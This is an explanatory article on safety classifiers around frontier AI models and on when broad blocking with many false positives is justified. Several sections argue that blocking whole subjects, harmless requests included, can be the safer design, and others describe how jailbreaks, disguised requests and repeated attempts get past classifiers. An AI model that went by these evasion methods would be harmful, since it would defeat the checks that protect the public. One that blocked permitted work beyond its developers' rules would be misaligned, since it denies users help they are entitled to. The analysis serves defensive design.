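# Safety classifiers around frontier AI models: when broad blocking with many false positives is the robust choice

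## How safety classifiers work around a model

A safety classifier is a small AI system that reads what goes into or comes out of a larger one and decides whether to block it. Companies that build the most capable language models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use these classifiers to keep their products from helping anyone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The classifiers also block harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's safeguards to block most requests related to biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and said it hoped to narrow these safeguards as soon as possible.

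People disagree about whether that was sensible. Supporters of broad blocking argue that people who want dangerous material will disguise their requests, so it is safer to block nearly everything on the subject and accept the errors. Supporters of precise filters think a well-trained classifier can recognize harmful requests within a subject, even disguised ones, without blocking most ordinary users. A more skeptical group expects determined attackers to get past any filter, however broad, and would rely mainly on other protections.

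Such filters grew out of content moderation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that set the pattern for the company's later filters, lists OpenAI's 2022 moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard among the forerunners. Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model that checks both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. The newer classifiers have a harder job because they have to hold up against people who spend days trying to defeat them.

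### Why a model that refuses also needs a filter

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training works much less well against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 percent with its refusal training alone and more than 95 percent with classifiers added. A developer can then train the model on the attacks that succeeded, but Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that what the model learned did not transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

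A separate classifier can also be smaller than the model it guards, because it has one narrow task. When a new attack turns up, a company can retrain the classifier without changing the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The companies therefore layer several imperfect defenses, including classifiers.

Much of the knowledge at issue is dual use, meaning that it has both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. OpenAI observed that simply complying or refusing works badly for such subjects, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would not be. It therefore trains its GPT-5 models to give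 as much help as the safety policy permits, instead of judging the user's intent and then complying or refusing. This training helps as long as the model behaves as its developers intended, and the classifier is there for cases where it doesn't.

The companies most fear a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most of the harmful requests in a domain. One leaked answer seldom gives much uplift, the term for what a model adds to a malicious user's abilities beyond other available tools. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training cannot check whether the instructions for any step are right. Sharma and colleagues reason that such a person would need detailed and dependable answers at nearly every step, which a universal jailbreak supplies. Red teaming, the practice of paying or asking people to try to defeat the safeguards, therefore usually involves giving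 testers a list of forbidden questions and having them look for one method that gets the model to answer them all.

### The path of a request

Suppose a cook asks Fable 5 why ground mustard seed becomes so pungent in cold water, and how to make a stronger batch. The question is harmless, but it is about chemistry and contains a word that also occurs in the name of a chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, explains that the filter should allow recipes for mustard but stop recipes for mustard gas.

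Classifiers run their first check before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, they examine every request and everything else the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. A cook who attached a history of the First World War to the question might trigger a classifier because of a page in the book.

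An input classifier turns all this into a score for how suspicious the material looks. In the design of Sharma and colleagues, the classifier is itself a language model. The system wraps the conversation in fixed instructions that end partway through a sentence about whether the dialog was harmful, and the classifier predicts how the sentence continues. The classifier blocks the material if the score is above a threshold. If the cook's question scores 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the question goes through.

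Any such threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the classifier blocks, such as the cook's question if it had scored 0.6. A false negative is a harmful one that it lets through, such as a request about mustard gas disguised well enough to score 0.4. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch the disguised request, but it would also block harmless questions from cooks and chemistry students that score between 0.3 and 0.5. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developers need a classifier that scores harmful and harmless text further apart.

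A second check runs while the model answers. Chatbots show their text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and users would not like to wait for a filter to inspect the finished answer. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues therefore gives a new score after every token. The score is an estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the text so far, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. The system cannot take back what the user has already seen, so harmful detail can get out if the stop comes too late. This happened in 1.17 percent of 10,000 jailbreak attempts in one test. During red teaming of an early version, a fault in the surrounding software also let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

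A later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), combines three techniques. An exchange classifier judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. A harmless request flagged by the first classifier can still be answered because, as Anthropic explains, the system escalates it instead of refusing it. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals instead of its text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model examines whatever the probe flags. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes much the same design, with classifiers that watch the internal activations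 of two of its three models and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, while other systems scan certain conversations in real time.

What happens after a block depends on the product. The system may refuse the request, or it may pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Fable 5 normally uses a fallback, which in autumn 2026 was Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. If the classifier had blocked the cook's question, the cook would have seen a notice of the switch and then, probably, a good explanation of mustard. Users can turn switching off. The conversation then pauses after a block, and they can reword the message or send it to another model themselves. Developers who use Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up. For people whose work repeatedly triggers the classifiers, both companies offer some form of trusted access, which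 loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

Some checks happen only after the model has responded. An attack may be spread over many requests, none of which looks alarming by itself. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to find such attacks. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

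### Training a classifier from a constitution

Anthropic's classifiers learn what to block from a constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and blocked content. (Anthropic also uses the word for a separate document that sets out Claude's values.) Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they wrote for chemical weapons. Its list of harmful topics covers acquiring, producing and weaponizing the chemicals most tightly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as getting around the controls on buying them. The list of harmless topics is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, soap and fireworks, high-school laboratory work, and topics worded like the forbidden ones, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up farm production. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical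 weapons content.

The developers then turn the rules into examples. A version of Claude that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers. For the constitution's cooking category, it might write questions about mustard, marinades and baking soda. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier the wrong thing. Language models then translate the examples, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, keeping the meaning, and so the label, the same. Training on many versions of a forbidden request gives the classifier a better chance of recognizing that request when it is worded in a new way.

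Sharma and colleagues got the best results when they trained the classifier from a language model that had learned to predict text but had not been trained to behave well. Versions with refusal training did worse, probably because they had already learned a different idea of harm, for example treating all talk of explosives as dangerous when the rules covered only chemical weapons. The developers train the model on the labeled examples and on harmless requests from outside contractors, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. For the output classifier, the training penalizes the gap between the score after each token and the label of the complete answer.

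Developers set the threshold last, based largely on ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues searched for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful blocks under fixed ceilings. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the filter could add at most half a percentage point to the unguarded model's false positives. On single questions from the same collection, they allowed up to 5 percent. They then tested the finished system on 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations to measure how often it interfered with ordinary use. If a classifier kept refusing a harmless kind of request, the developers could add it to the harmless list and retrain the classifier.

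That list matters for security as well as convenience. In one comparison, adding the examples generated from it improved the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40 percent. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to better calibration. A well-calibrated classifier gives harmless chemistry low scores, so developers can lower the blocking threshold without causing too many false positives.

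OpenAI has also released classifiers that need no training on a particular set of rules. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), read a written policy when they are used and reason about whether a text breaks it, so operators can change the rules by editing the policy. According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still perform better, and the reasoning is slow and expensive. For its in-house version, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content it should check, and it runs some of the checks in the background so that users do not have to wait.

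### Two meanings of "broad"

A filter can block a great many harmless requests for two quite different reasons, and people use the word "broad" for both.

The company may have lowered the threshold. Suppose the earlier classifier, whose rules forbid only chemical weapons, now blocks at 0.15 instead of 0.5. The cook's question, which scores 0.2, is now blocked even though it is still harmless under the rules, because the company has decided to block on even slight signs of a violation. Who gets blocked now depends on whatever raises the score a little, perhaps a technical word or an odd turn of phrase, and the cook may well get through by rewording the question.

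The company may instead have written wider rules. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but the constitution puts all of chemistry in scope, and the classifier is retrained on matching examples, the cook's question now scores 0.95 because it is about a chemical reaction. The classifier is confident, and its answer is correct under its rules. Rewording the question will not help unless it hides the fact that the question is about chemistry. This is broad blocking in the strict, topic-level sense, where the filter stops nearly everything on a subject, whatever the apparent purpose. A precise or fine-grained filter uses rules meant to separate harmful from harmless requests within the subject.

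Low thresholds and wide rules therefore need different remedies. A larger classifier or better training data can reduce the false positives from a low threshold, because a classifier that better recognizes harmless questions about mustard will score the cook's question 0.02 instead of 0.2. Under wide rules, the same improvement only makes the classifier block the question more reliably, and it stays blocked until someone rewrites the rules. Wide rules also change what an error count measures. Anthropic's post on its biology safeguards describes false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content that is out of scope. By that definition, blocking a virologist's innocent question is not an error if the rules put virology in scope, even though the question is harmless.

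In practice companies often change both at once. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, and its successor added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Between the two, the developers wrote a different constitution with a much longer section on harmless content, reset the thresholds and enlarged the training data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one change. Although the successor was designed to be precise, its instructions were still broad in the strict sense on one point. They called for blocking any conversation that tried to teach the model a cipher, whatever the encoded message said, which would have included a child's secret-code game.

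Fable 5's biology filter is a clearer case. Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and for Fable 5 Anthropic extended the coverage to most of biology and chemistry. When it relaxed the filter in August 2026, it rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks then fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Both times, Anthropic changed the rules, but its diagram of the change shows a single boundary sliding along a line from benign to harmful, which would fit a change of threshold equally well.

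Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a larger safety margin for cybersecurity than any earlier model had. A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a company blocks on purpose to catch disguised harmful ones too. It is harder to tell which method Anthropic used for cybersecurity, because it did not say whether it had widened the margin by lowering a threshold or by making the rules cover more requests. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, narrowed the filter in one respect and widened it in another. Anthropic stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code, since defenders do most of that work, but kept blocking searches in compiled programs. It also chose a wider safety margin around what remained forbidden, because the new model was more capable at hacking.

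## The case for blocking a whole subject

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Someone who asked what a blood test result meant would probably have got the answer from Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic expected the biology block and the large safety margin in cybersecurity to frustrate people with ordinary questions. It explained in August that it had accepted this frustration in biology because the harm from misuse there "could potentially be catastrophic".

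### Why Anthropic set the filters so wide

At the launch, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that the narrow biological weapons filter on its earlier models was enough. Its models had become better at practical scientific work, and it worried about well-resourced malicious groups. Its example was predicting whether a virus's outer shell will still assemble after a genetic change. Gene therapy researchers need to know this because they use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, made these predictions better than AI systems built specifically for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

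After its own tests, Anthropic was still unsure how dangerous the unfiltered model was. In the system card, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, which would be useful to a weapons program.

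A narrow filter has to recognize a bad purpose, and people can hide their purposes. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, so a request for help growing it may read the same whoever sends it. Anthropic argued that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this by making dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment as evidence that such actors exist, since the assessment lists several states as probably running active biological and chemical weapons programs. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The words "could support" leave open what the scientists intended, and a filter faces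 the same uncertainty with every dual-use request.

Anthropic estimated that building a more precise filter before releasing the model would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The estimate is hard to check from outside, but it is consistent with the company first narrowing the biology filter on August 7, about eight weeks after the launch. Releasing early also gave Anthropic real traffic in which to find false positives.

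A company can also loosen a wide filter a month after launch, but it cannot take back dangerous instructions that its model has already given out under a narrow one. Nathan Lambert, who objected to other safeguards in Fable 5, accepted its biology and cybersecurity filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he described them as frustrating for users but called Anthropic "intellectually consistent" for using them.

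### A filtered model or no model

People outside Anthropic who defended the launch also argued that a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 had not lost an answer from an unfiltered Fable 5, because Anthropic was never going to offer that model to the public. The realistic alternative was for everyone to use Opus 4.8 all the time, whereas the filters sent people to it in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

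The model's release history supports this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its first model of this strength, only to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient at the time, and that it released a public version less than three months later. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 then because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic gave a similar reason in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer the newer Fable to everyone.

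The argument works well for most people. A novelist or an accountant got a much better model in June and rarely triggered the filter. A biologist got no help with biology from Fable 5, but withholding the model would not have given them any either.

This argument has two weaknesses, though. It relies on Anthropic's own account of what it would otherwise have done, and a company could defend almost any restriction by saying that the alternative was to release nothing. It also stops justifying the broad filter once a company has had the weeks or months it needed to build a precise one, because the precise filter is then the realistic alternative.

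### What the cybersecurity filter covers

Anthropic did not try to block all of cybersecurity, because defenders of computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers. In the summer of 2026, it published the four categories that its classifiers learn to tell apart. In these categories, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

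| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the filter to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
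| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analyzing logs, studying for a certificate, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow it, though some false positives will occur |

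The categories rest on different kinds of judgment. Anthropic prohibits the first group because it helps attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders regularly use some of the techniques in it. High-risk requests are part of security professionals' daily work. Whether one is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing the work and whether they have permission, which a filter usually cannot determine from the text.

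For vulnerability finding, the line between high-risk and low-risk requests depends on what other AI models can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. Today it would give an attacker nothing, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The same request can therefore go from high-risk to low-risk, and Anthropic has to keep redrawing the line as other models improve.

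### The safety margin

The safety margin includes most of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic illustrated the idea with a diagram that places requests on a line from benign through ambiguous to harmful. A search for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it may serve defense, while an attempt to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful. The classifiers block everything past a certain boundary. For earlier models, the boundary lies a little way inside the benign part of the line, and the benign requests past it form the safety margin. For Fable 5, the boundary lies much closer to the benign end. The margin is wider, so the classifiers block more benign requests and miss fewer harmful ones.

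Three more rows show what happens when a jailbreak succeeds. In row C, a minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request falls within the safety margin, so the help the user gets is very unlikely to be harmful. In row D, a narrow jailbreak gets past the margin, and the user obtains one specific kind of harmful help. Row E shows a universal jailbreak. Anthropic placed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in row C.

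A wide margin can turn a serious jailbreak into a minor one. Suppose harmful material begins at 6 on a scale of how dangerous requests are, and the filter blocks everything above 5, which makes the margin 1 point wide. A jailbreak that makes every request look 2 points safer gives the attacker everything up to 7, including some harmful material. If the company had put the boundary at 3, the same jailbreak would have reached only 5, and everything it opened up would have been harmless. The margin keeps harmful material blocked as long as it is wider than the number of points by which the jailbreak makes requests look safer.

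### When a block costs less than a miss

Anthropic explained its margin without any arithmetic, but a short calculation shows when such a margin makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *c* the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and *H* the cost of answering it if it is harmful. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when *pH* > *c* − *pc*, which rearranges to

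*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*).

Suppose a wrongful block causes a user $1 worth of trouble and a missed harmful request does $999,999 of damage on average. Blocking a request is then the better choice whenever its chance of being harmful is above one in a million. A company that accepts these figures should block a request that has one chance in 100,000 of being harmful, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 such blocks will be mistakes. A high rate of false positives therefore doesn't by itself show that the filter is badly made.

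Blocking causes users less trouble when a fallback model answers instead. Anthropic called an answer from Opus a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable. If a good fallback reduces the cost to the user from $1 to 10 cents, the break-even probability drops to about one in ten million, and the company can justify blocking many more requests. The fallback also gives an attacker some help, so *H* should include only the harm that the stronger model would add.

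A fallback helps some users more than others. Opus 4.8 could probably explain a blood test about as well as Fable 5 could, so the patient lost little. But a researcher designing a new drug may need an ability that the weaker model lacks, in which case *c* stays high. In dual-use work, this is often the same ability that Anthropic wants to keep from attackers.

The rule also explains why a company might widen the margin when a model improves, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter. A model that is better at hacking does more damage when the filter misses something, so *H* rises and the break-even probability falls.

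But *H* is very hard to estimate. It should be the average damage from one missed request, and most misses lead to nothing because a single answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. If the company instead used the full cost of a pandemic, say $10 trillion, it would have to block anything with more than one chance in ten trillion of being harmful, including ordinary requests such as recipes. Even two careful people who agree on the rule can disagree about the average damage by a factor of a thousand and end up with very different filters.

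### How disguise widens the filter

The probability *p* that a question about blood tests is harmful seems far too low to justify a block, even at a threshold of one in ten million, but it rises if attackers learn to disguise harmful requests as medical questions. The filter can classify a request only by what it looks like, so *p* rises for every request that looks like a medical question.

Suppose a classifier scores requests within one subject, this time on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 (written N(0,1)), and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve centered on 4 (N(4,1)). The company sets the threshold at 2, halfway between the two centers. About 2.3 percent of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above its center, and the same share lies more than two below,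 so the filter blocks about 2.3 percent of harmless requests and misses about 2.3 percent of harmful ones.

Now suppose attackers find a disguise that lowers every harmful score by 2. The harmful curve is now centered on 2, right at the threshold, so half of the harmful requests get through. To bring the misses back to 2.3 percent, the company has to lower the threshold to 0. That is the center of the harmless curve, so the filter now blocks half of all harmless requests on the subject, even though those requests have not changed.

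The blocking rule shows whether such a large change is justified. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block. These two factors cancel out, so the best threshold is where the two curves are equally high. That point is 2 before the disguise and 1 after it. At a threshold of 1, the filter blocks 16 percent of harmless requests and misses 16 percent of harmful ones. At a score of 0, the harmless curve is about 7.4 times as high as the harmful one, so lowering the threshold that far makes sense only if a miss does about 74,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Disguise therefore justifies the broadest filter only if the company also believes that misses are extremely harmful, which is why Anthropic's argument starts with the risk of catastrophe.

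### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose request fails can send another. If each try has a 2.3 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is about 90 percent (1 − 0.977^100). If the company can reduce the chance per try to 0.05 percent, that falls to about 5 percent.

With the disguise in place, the company has to lower the threshold to about −1.3 to get there.

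| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Disguised harmful requests missed | Chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 90% |
| −1.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 5% |

A filter that blocks 90 percent of harmless requests on its subject resembles the biology filter that Anthropic launched. Only the bottom row gives much protection against a patient attacker, so a company that fears such attackers may see little point in blocking only part of the subject. The total disruption can still be modest if the subject accounts for a small share of requests. All of Fable 5's filters together triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

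The difference grows when an attacker needs many answers. Someone who needs 20 separate pieces of help would need about 870 tries on average at a 2.3 percent success rate, and about 40,000 at 0.05 percent. Anthropic said it wanted to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. A company has many more chances to detect an attacker who sends 40,000 suspicious requests than one who sends 870.

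The company can also reach this level of protection by writing wider rules, as Anthropic did for biology. A classifier might check only whether a request is about biology. Suppose requests on other subjects score around 0 and biology requests score around 6, because subjects are easier to tell apart than purposes. A disguise that lowers biology scores by 2 leaves them centered on 4. With a threshold of 2, the classifier still misses only 2.3 percent of the disguised biology requests, and it blocks 2.3 percent of requests on other subjects. The company blocks nearly all harmless biology requests in exchange for a classifier that still works against disguised ones. This is a good trade only if attackers find it harder to hide a request's subject than its purpose.

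### Where the calculation breaks down

The bell curves represent each request by a single score, but Fable 5's cybersecurity filter is a cascade that combines a probe with a language model. Suppose the probe uses a threshold of 0 and so flags half of harmless requests and 97.7 percent of disguised harmful ones. If the language model then clears 90 percent of the harmless requests it receives and blocks 95 percent of the harmful ones, the system blocks 5 percent of harmless requests and misses about 7 percent of harmful ones. A single-score filter would have to block about 29 percent of harmless requests to match that miss rate.

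A company with a good second signal no longer has to choose between a broad filter and one that lets harmful requests through. But the second signal helps only if the disguise doesn't affect it too, and attackers will look for disguises that get past both. Companies will need experiments, not just arithmetic, to learn whether they can find signals that remain reliable against these attackers.

Sometimes nothing in the text of a request distinguishes a legitimate user from a malicious one. A security professional with a client's permission and a criminal without it may send identical requests. The classifier's scores for the two groups then have the same distribution, so a threshold that blocks 90 percent of the criminals also blocks 90 percent of the professionals. This is the situation in much of Anthropic's high-risk category. Even with a better-trained classifier, a company in this situation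 can only block nearly everyone, allow nearly everyone, or check who is asking.

The calculation also assumes that every attacker's disguise lowers the score by exactly 2 points. If attackers can lower their scores as far as they like, they can get past any threshold short of one that blocks everything, and a wider margin only makes them work a little longer. Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose this makes the disguised scores spread out twice as much, still centered on 2. To keep misses at 2.3 percent, the company then has to catch more of the skilled attackers by lowering the threshold from 0 to −2, which blocks 97.7 percent of harmless requests.

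Companies can also adapt, and one that adapts faster than its attackers can narrow its filter over time. When a company retrains a classifier on a new disguise, harmful requests score higher again and the company can raise its threshold. Better training on harmless requests also helps. If it moves the center of the harmless curve from 0 to −1, the company can lower its threshold from 0 to −0.5 and still reduce the share of harmless requests it blocks from 50 percent to 31 percent. Something like this may have happened with Fable 5.1. Its cybersecurity filter had a wider safety margin, but Anthropic reported that it produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's filter did at launch.

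Real attempts are not independent either. A classifier gives the same text about the same score each time, so sending the same request 100 times leaves the overall chance of success near 2.3 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the calculation predicts. Anthropic allowed for this in one test by giving an automated attacker 400 turns and letting it restart or rewind the conversation whenever the filter blocked it. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, their next request may have a 90 percent chance of getting through instead of 2.3 percent, and so may requests from anyone else who learns the method.

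The company can limit retries by closing the accounts of people who keep triggering the filter. Suppose each blocked request brings a 5 percent chance of losing the account. An attacker with a 2.3 percent chance of success per try then has about a 32 percent chance of getting one answer before the account closes. At 0.05 percent per try, the chance is about 1 percent. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and perhaps money.

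Broad blocking interferes with this second defense. With the original threshold of 2 and no disguise, a harmful request is about 42 times as likely to trigger the filter as a harmless one, so a block is strong evidence against the sender. With a threshold of −1.3 and the disguise, a harmful request is only about 1.1 times as likely to trigger it. A company that closed accounts after such blocks would mostly punish students and nurses. A company that blocks broadly therefore needs a separate, stricter test for deciding whom to investigate, such as a second threshold or a later search through stored conversations for patterns of misuse.

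Finally, a disguised request is often less useful to the attacker than an open one, though the calculation treats them as equally useful. Someone who hides a purpose by asking a vaguer question gets a vaguer answer, and someone who splits a plan into innocent-looking pieces has to put the answers together correctly. Anthropic's scheme for rating jailbreaks gives a lower score for capability gain when a technique produces many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker then needs expert judgment to choose among them. If stronger disguise produces worse answers, attackers can disguise their requests only so far before the answers become useless. A modest margin may then be enough, and the company can allow more harmless requests.

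Disguising a request is more useful to attackers in dual-use research, because the disguise may not make the answer any less useful. Someone who falsely claims to be working on a vaccine may still get accurate instructions for growing the pathogen. The case for blocking a whole subject is therefore strongest in dual-use research, but blocking also does the most harm there, because vaccine researchers need the same instructions.

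## The pink elephant problem: policing a subject or an intention

A company that blocks a whole subject is betting that attackers can lie more easily about why they want an answer than about what the answer is about. The psychological puzzle of trying not to think of a white bear or a pink elephant helps explain why this is often a good bet, and why a company can't simply tell its model to avoid the subject.

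### People and white bears

Dostoyevsky raised the puzzle in 1863, according to *Thought Suppression*, a Harvard web page about the psychologist Daniel Wegner's research. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues reported the first experiments in 1987, in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. They asked 34 students to spend five minutes alone saying whatever came into their heads, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Half the students tried not to think of one during those five minutes, then tried to think of one for another five. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

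The students reported thinking of the bear about 7 times in five minutes while suppressing the thought, compared with about 19 times while trying to have it. The instruction to suppress it worked to some extent, but the thought still came back more than once a minute. Students who suppressed the thought first reported it about 22 times when they were later told to think of the bear, compared with about 16 times for those who started with that task.

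In a second experiment, Wegner and colleagues told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. This made the later rebound much smaller, though it didn't reliably reduce how often the students thought of the bear while trying to suppress it.

Wegner later developed ironic process theory, which explains the rebound by two mental processes. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes one process that searches, with effort, for other things to think about and another that monitors for the unwanted thought. Monitoring takes little effort, but it keeps the thought easily accessible, so the thought returns when the person stops trying to suppress it or has to concentrate on something else.

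The evidence for the rebound is weaker than its fame suggests. Niczyporuk reviewed the research and found that suppression usually works while people are doing it, unless another task is taking up their attention. In three pooled analyses, between 18 and 46 percent of the results showed the opposite of a rebound. In one, the rebound effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023) found no rebound three months after people had practiced suppressing their fears. The safest conclusion is that telling people to avoid a thought makes it less frequent but doesn't get rid of it.

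### Telling a model to avoid a subject

We might expect something similar in language models, because an instruction not to mention elephants puts the word "elephants" into the text the model uses to predict what to write next.

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tested this on the models of the time. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities and is instructed not to bring up American ones. They wrote conversations that tended to lead toward a forbidden topic, then had each model write the last reply with and without the ban. They also trained two of the models to obey such bans.

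| Model | Replies that mention the topic, no ban | Replies that mention the topic, with ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |

Castricato and colleagues say that naming a topic in the instructions makes a model more likely to mention it. Their figures show this effect in only one of four models, where the increase was three percentage points. Banning the topic made no difference to another model and worked partially on the other two. When a user asked about the forbidden topic directly, the untrained OpenHermes models sometimes answered the question and then apologized that they weren't allowed to discuss it.

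A language model wrote conversations that ended with a forbidden mention, then criticized the last reply in each and rewrote it without the mention. Castricato and colleagues trained the OpenHermes models to prefer the rewritten replies. The test used different topics from the training, so the models had learned to obey bans in general. The instructions also gave the model something else to talk about, much as Wegner gave his students a red Volkswagen to think about.

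Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the rebound directly in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts, such as a request to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep, followed by zero to several hundred words of filler. They then measured how likely the model was to produce the banned word next. In most of the models, the word was more likely soon after the ban than after a lot of filler. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models tested, showed little or no rebound.

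This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The baseline also contained the ban, but further back in the text, so part of the rebound may come from the model having just read the word "sheep". Mann and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they measured the probability of a single word and did not have the models write full answers.

A more recent experiment examined both what models wrote and what was going on inside them. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked the small model Llama 3.1 8B for descriptions, for instance of an Arctic landscape. With no further instruction, 10 percent of the answers mentioned the concept under study, such as a white bear. When the prompt told the model to leave the concept out, none did. (Ramnauth and Scassellati say they excluded answers that broke the ban from their analyses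 of suppression, so the zero may overstate how well it worked.)

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the model's internal signals, which is the same idea as an activation probe. A language model processes text in layers, and at the layer where the ban made the most difference, the average score was 0.79 out of 1 with the ban and 0.16 when the prompt did not mention the concept. Across the layers overall, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt banned it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. A full white bear effect would have made the banned concept the easiest to detect, and they did not generally find this.

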